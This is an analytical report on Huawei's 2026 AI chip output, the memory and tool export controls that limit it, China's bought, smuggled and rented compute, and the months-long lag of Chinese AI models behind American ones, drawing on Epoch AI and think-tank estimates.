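Epoch AI's model of Huawei is the most detailed estimate of Chinese output. It assumes that memory limits production and calculates how many chips each supply of memory can support.

Huawei's assumed 80% share of the 13 million stockpiled stacks of foreign HBM comes to 166 million GB. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of this in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging, so those chips used up 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same loss. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

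The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that face smuggling allegations, assumes a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative.

The last column multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by each chip's arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100, giving totals in H100-equivalents. The Ascend 950 does 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 does 1.98 quadrillion, so one 950 counts as 0.51. The older 910C counts as 0.76, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

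| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to phone memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's production is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 per chip. On these estimates, Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, Huawei's computing power would reach 6% of Nvidia's.

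The chip count agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. It is harder to reconcile with Huawei's production target for 2026, which the American Enterprise Institute gives as 1.6 million logic dies. Each 950 has two dies, so 1.07 million chips would need 2.14 million dies. Unless Huawei raised its target or has dies in stock, logic dies may run short before memory does, and Epoch AI's estimate would be too high.

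H100-equivalents probably overstate Huawei's computing power, because they measure chips' theoretical speed. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so customers get less of that speed in practice. Huawei does better at connecting chips. Its new system links up to 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. However, Nvidia's 72 can all communicate at full speed at once, while data crossing Huawei's larger system passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

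### What happens when China makes more memory

Epoch AI also asks what Huawei could make if it had to rely on Chinese HBM.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
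| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The smuggling case is deliberately extreme. Huawei would have to smuggle more than $40 billion of memory in a year, and Nvidia would still make nine times as much computing power as Huawei. The 2030 case assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Those HBM wafers would be 18 times its HBM wafer capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI describes the 2030 calculation as much rougher than the others.

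The domestic-memory case excludes the 950PR, even though its memory could also be Chinese. Counting the chip's 750,000 units would raise Huawei's 2026 output from 120,000 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

The ratio for any single year also depends heavily on when production takes off. CXMT is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI treats forecasts of its capacity as levels for the end of each year. It also allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip. These assumptions are reasonable, but together they cut the 2026 domestic-memory estimate by three-quarters. Even so, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times at the extremes of its ranges for 2026 to 2028.

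Huawei's shortage of memory explains most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 its weaker chips should matter almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's. Multiplying the two gives a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so the total gap should still be about 100 times.

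Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory in 2028 is also uncertain, because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, while reports range from 192 GB to a terabyte. If each chip had more memory, it would do less arithmetic per gigabyte, and Nvidia could build fewer chips from the same supply of memory.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce chips with 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The two companies' chips may even offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300, which has twice the bandwidth, costs about $40,000.

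### Why another estimate says 1–2%

IAPS says that China's domestic production of AI chips in 2026 will be only 1–2% of what American companies produce. IAPS must be measuring computing power, because Huawei alone would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

The IAPS figure covers all Chinese and American makers. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, so the American total is well above Nvidia's. If the other American designers add half as much computing power as Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, the American total is about 35 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production, so all Chinese makers would produce 1.1 million, or 3% of the American total. If only chips with Chinese memory count as domestic, the Chinese total falls to about 630,000, or 1.8%.

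The two estimates are therefore compatible if IAPS excludes chips that depend on foreign parts, which is plausible, but IAPS doesn't explain its calculation. It attributes the low ratio to controls on chip-making equipment, which it calls highly effective, but the memory control, Nvidia's designs and the much larger American market also lower the ratio.

### Which control does what

Tool controls affect both the number of dies Huawei can get and the speed of each one. By a rough calculation, the controls might explain a factor of 2.4 in the speed gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950. TSMC's 5 nm-class transistors are about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's, and Nvidia uses roughly twice the area of logic. The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the Ascend 950, so a further factor of 2.8 is left for chip design, clock speed and power.

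The tool controls probably explain the difference in density and, because they lower yields, much of the difference in area. They may also explain some of the rest, since less efficient transistors limit how fast a chip can run without overheating. The density gap will matter more as Nvidia moves to its Rubin chips, whose transistors are about twice as dense as SMIC's.

The headline figure of 4% misses much of the memory control's effect, because Huawei's 950PR and 950DT count as the same number of H100-equivalents despite their different memory. If Huawei could buy enough foreign HBM to make all 750,000 of its 950PRs as 950DTs instead, its output in H100-equivalents wouldn't change, but the memory bandwidth of those chips would rise by 150%.

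Controls on finished chips can have the largest short-term effect. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide as much computing power as three million H100s, over three times Huawei's expected output for the year.

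CFR also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That fits Epoch AI's figures only if Huawei's output is limited to chips with Chinese HBM. If all of Huawei's chips are counted, a hundredfold increase would take it well past Nvidia.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, compares controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips and finds that the recent loosening of the rules reduces the performance gap between them from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This measures what the rules allow, but the effect on China also depends on how many chips it buys. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, so low sales since then are partly China's choice.

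The effect of the controls is hard to estimate because no comparable country went through the same AI boom without them. Comparing the periods before and after each control doesn't help much, because BIS introduced the HBM control and a large set of tool controls on the same day in December 2024. The controls also reinforce one another. For example, a ban on HBM hurts China more if CXMT can't buy the tools to make it. Adding up separate percentages for tools, memory and chips would therefore misstate the combined effect, even if someone had measured each one.

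### The chips China buys, smuggles and rents

Domestic production supplies only part of the computing power available to Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated each source separately.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
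| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only about a third of the total comes from Chinese-designed chips, and many of those contain foreign dies or memory. The largest share is computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, mainly in South-East Asia. Renting was generally legal when Zakaria made the estimate, but BIS's November 2026 rule now restricts much of it.

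The table also understates the importance of the legal purchases. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but match about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, including a case in which US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. As a check, it also multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives a median of about 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses about how much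 smuggling stays hidden.

Rented computing is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and its author is not aware of cloud providers sharing the true number with anyone. Nick Corvino tried to avoid this problem in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training need. Corvino got a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, assumed that the whole fleet is only 20% utilised, and also arrived at 2.8 million. That agreement depends on the utilisation assumption, since 30% would give 1.9 million and 10% would give 5.6 million.

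A newer, higher estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of it, according to the Russian-language article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP expects rented computing to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. On these figures, the controls haven't stopped China's computing power from growing quickly, and much of the growth comes from American technology.

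Estimates of China's share of the world total range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, a falling share. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. This estimate uses customs records and includes chips that China makes itself.
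- ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which includes rented chips, would be about 14% of a world total of 20 million.
- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15% and the United States 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset.

Even by the higher estimates, China as a whole has little more AI computing power than a few American companies each have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and that Google owned about 5 million.

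### One data centre from above

Satellite images provide some evidence of a data centre's electricity use that doesn't depend on sales figures. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much heat the building gives off, and so how much electricity its chips use. It checked the electricity figure against the site's substation and backup generators, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

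Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and 170 MW of electrical power. Xataka reports that it contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The site has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Land clearing at the Horinger data centre began in October 2023. The first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents, and two more followed in 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to have 141,000 by early 2028. It also finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site in early 2028 would have about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Horinger would have less than 3% as much.

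Chips seem to limit Horinger more than electricity does. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do 40% as much computing. China can partly make up for this by using more electricity, but it needs more chips to do so.

Horinger is a poor guide to China as a whole, though, because it has only about 3% of ChinaTalk's total for Chinese computing power. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the tool controls work, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

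### Slower chips, but not much slower models

China's AI models are only a few months behind those of the United States, despite a large gap in computing power. On 3 December 2026, the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, according to the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka measures how far an open model is behind by finding when a public closed model first scored at least as well on a fixed set of tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and by 3 December that lead had grown to 93 days. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind on release. Across these few models, the gap did not clearly widen as the controls tightened.

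Other tests show longer delays. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been an average of four months behind on its general capability index since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. A joint American and British assessment also found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in that field, according to Heffernan.

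*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4–6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. These studies also compare open with closed models, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's open model, for example, is American and was 175 days behind. Companies in both countries may also have stronger models they haven't released.

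A large computing gap can produce a short delay because AI improves so quickly. Suppose one laboratory has 16 times as much training computing as another. The smaller laboratory doesn't have to match it to equal its old models, but only has to reach the level the larger one had at the time. The delay is

months behind = 12 × ln(computing gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year since 2010. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for the same result. If they cut it to a third each year, effective computing power grows by a factor of about 12 each year (4.1 × 3).

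| Computing gap | Months behind |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 |
| 16 times | 13 |
| 30 times | 16 |
| 100 times | 22 |

IFP uses the same 16-fold gap in training computing and, as Heffernan reports, also finds that it should put China about 13 months behind. If the gap would have been fourfold without controls, the controls would be delaying China by about six months. This is only an illustration, but it shows why even very effective controls might delay China's models by months instead of years.

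IFP estimates that the actual delay is 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is cheap because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments. It probably explains some of the difference, but IFP's estimate that it recovers about half of the lead is hard to check because smuggled chips and efficient training would also narrow the gap. China denies that its companies engage in malicious distillation. Anthropic, an American AI company that supports tighter controls and competes with the Chinese laboratories, also blames distillation, along with loopholes in access to computing power.

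Efficiency is another explanation. Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP that limited access to computing and capital has pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient models. This helps them get more from each chip, but Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American companies can use them on more chips, so efficiency alone shouldn't close the gap for long.

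Chinese laboratories can also devote a larger share of their computing power to research because they have fewer users to serve, as Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out. Epoch AI says that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Suppose an American laboratory has 1.7 million H100-equivalents and uses half for research, while a Chinese one has 100,000 and uses 80%. The American laboratory then has 17 times as much computing power in total, but about 11 times as much for research. By the formula, that difference saves the Chinese laboratory about two months.

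A single training run also needs less computing than one might expect from the totals. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the model uses 40 billion parameters at a time and reads 30 trillion tokens, training takes 7.2 trillion trillion operations, at six operations per parameter per token. The accelerators could finish in about a week if they were as fast as the 910C and ran at 30% of their top speed. That much computing is well within China's reach, though the estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and faulty hardware.

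### What the laboratories say

Chinese companies disagree about how much the controls hurt. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells chips, so it has a reason to sound confident, but its growth gives the claim some support. It made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and may make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's chip count should rise by only about a third. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) says that the ban on EUV machines has held, but argues that older lithography machines are letting Huawei catch up anyway.

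Much of Huawei's growth in 2026 comes from using slower memory and the last of the foreign stockpile. Growing at the same rate in 2027, when the stockpile should be gone, would be more impressive.

The companies that train models sound less confident. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations that China would soon take the lead. Interconnects reports that researchers at Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, were shocked by a joke that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to work with.

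DeepSeek's experience shows why having chips doesn't always mean having useful computing power. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still used Western chips to generate most of the text it served at the time. More Chinese companies now use domestic chips, and their complaints should help Huawei improve its software. But in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

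### Whether scarcity has yet to bite

The controls may also have a delayed effect. Chinese laboratories developed their 2026 models while they could still use legally bought H800s and H20s, smuggled Nvidia chips, and Ascend chips with stockpiled memory. Some of those supplies have stopped or are running out. Meanwhile, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Unless China can import or rent far more chips, the computing gap should widen.

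Even then, the models may not fall much further behind. By the formula, widening the gap in training computing from 16 to 30 times adds only about three months. A difference that small would be hard to detect, because the choice of test changes the result by more than that. Supporters of the controls could also keep saying that the effect is still to come, so the argument needs a deadline. If Chinese models are no further behind by the end of 2028, and rented or smuggled chips haven't made up the shortage, a delayed effect will no longer be a good explanation.

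A shortage of chips should sooner affect how much Chinese companies can do with their models. If an American and a Chinese company have equally good models but the American one has 16 times as many equivalent chips, it can run 16 times as many copies. The extra copies help it serve customers, and also help with research if AI systems do much of that work. Comparing the best models' test scores would not reveal this difference.
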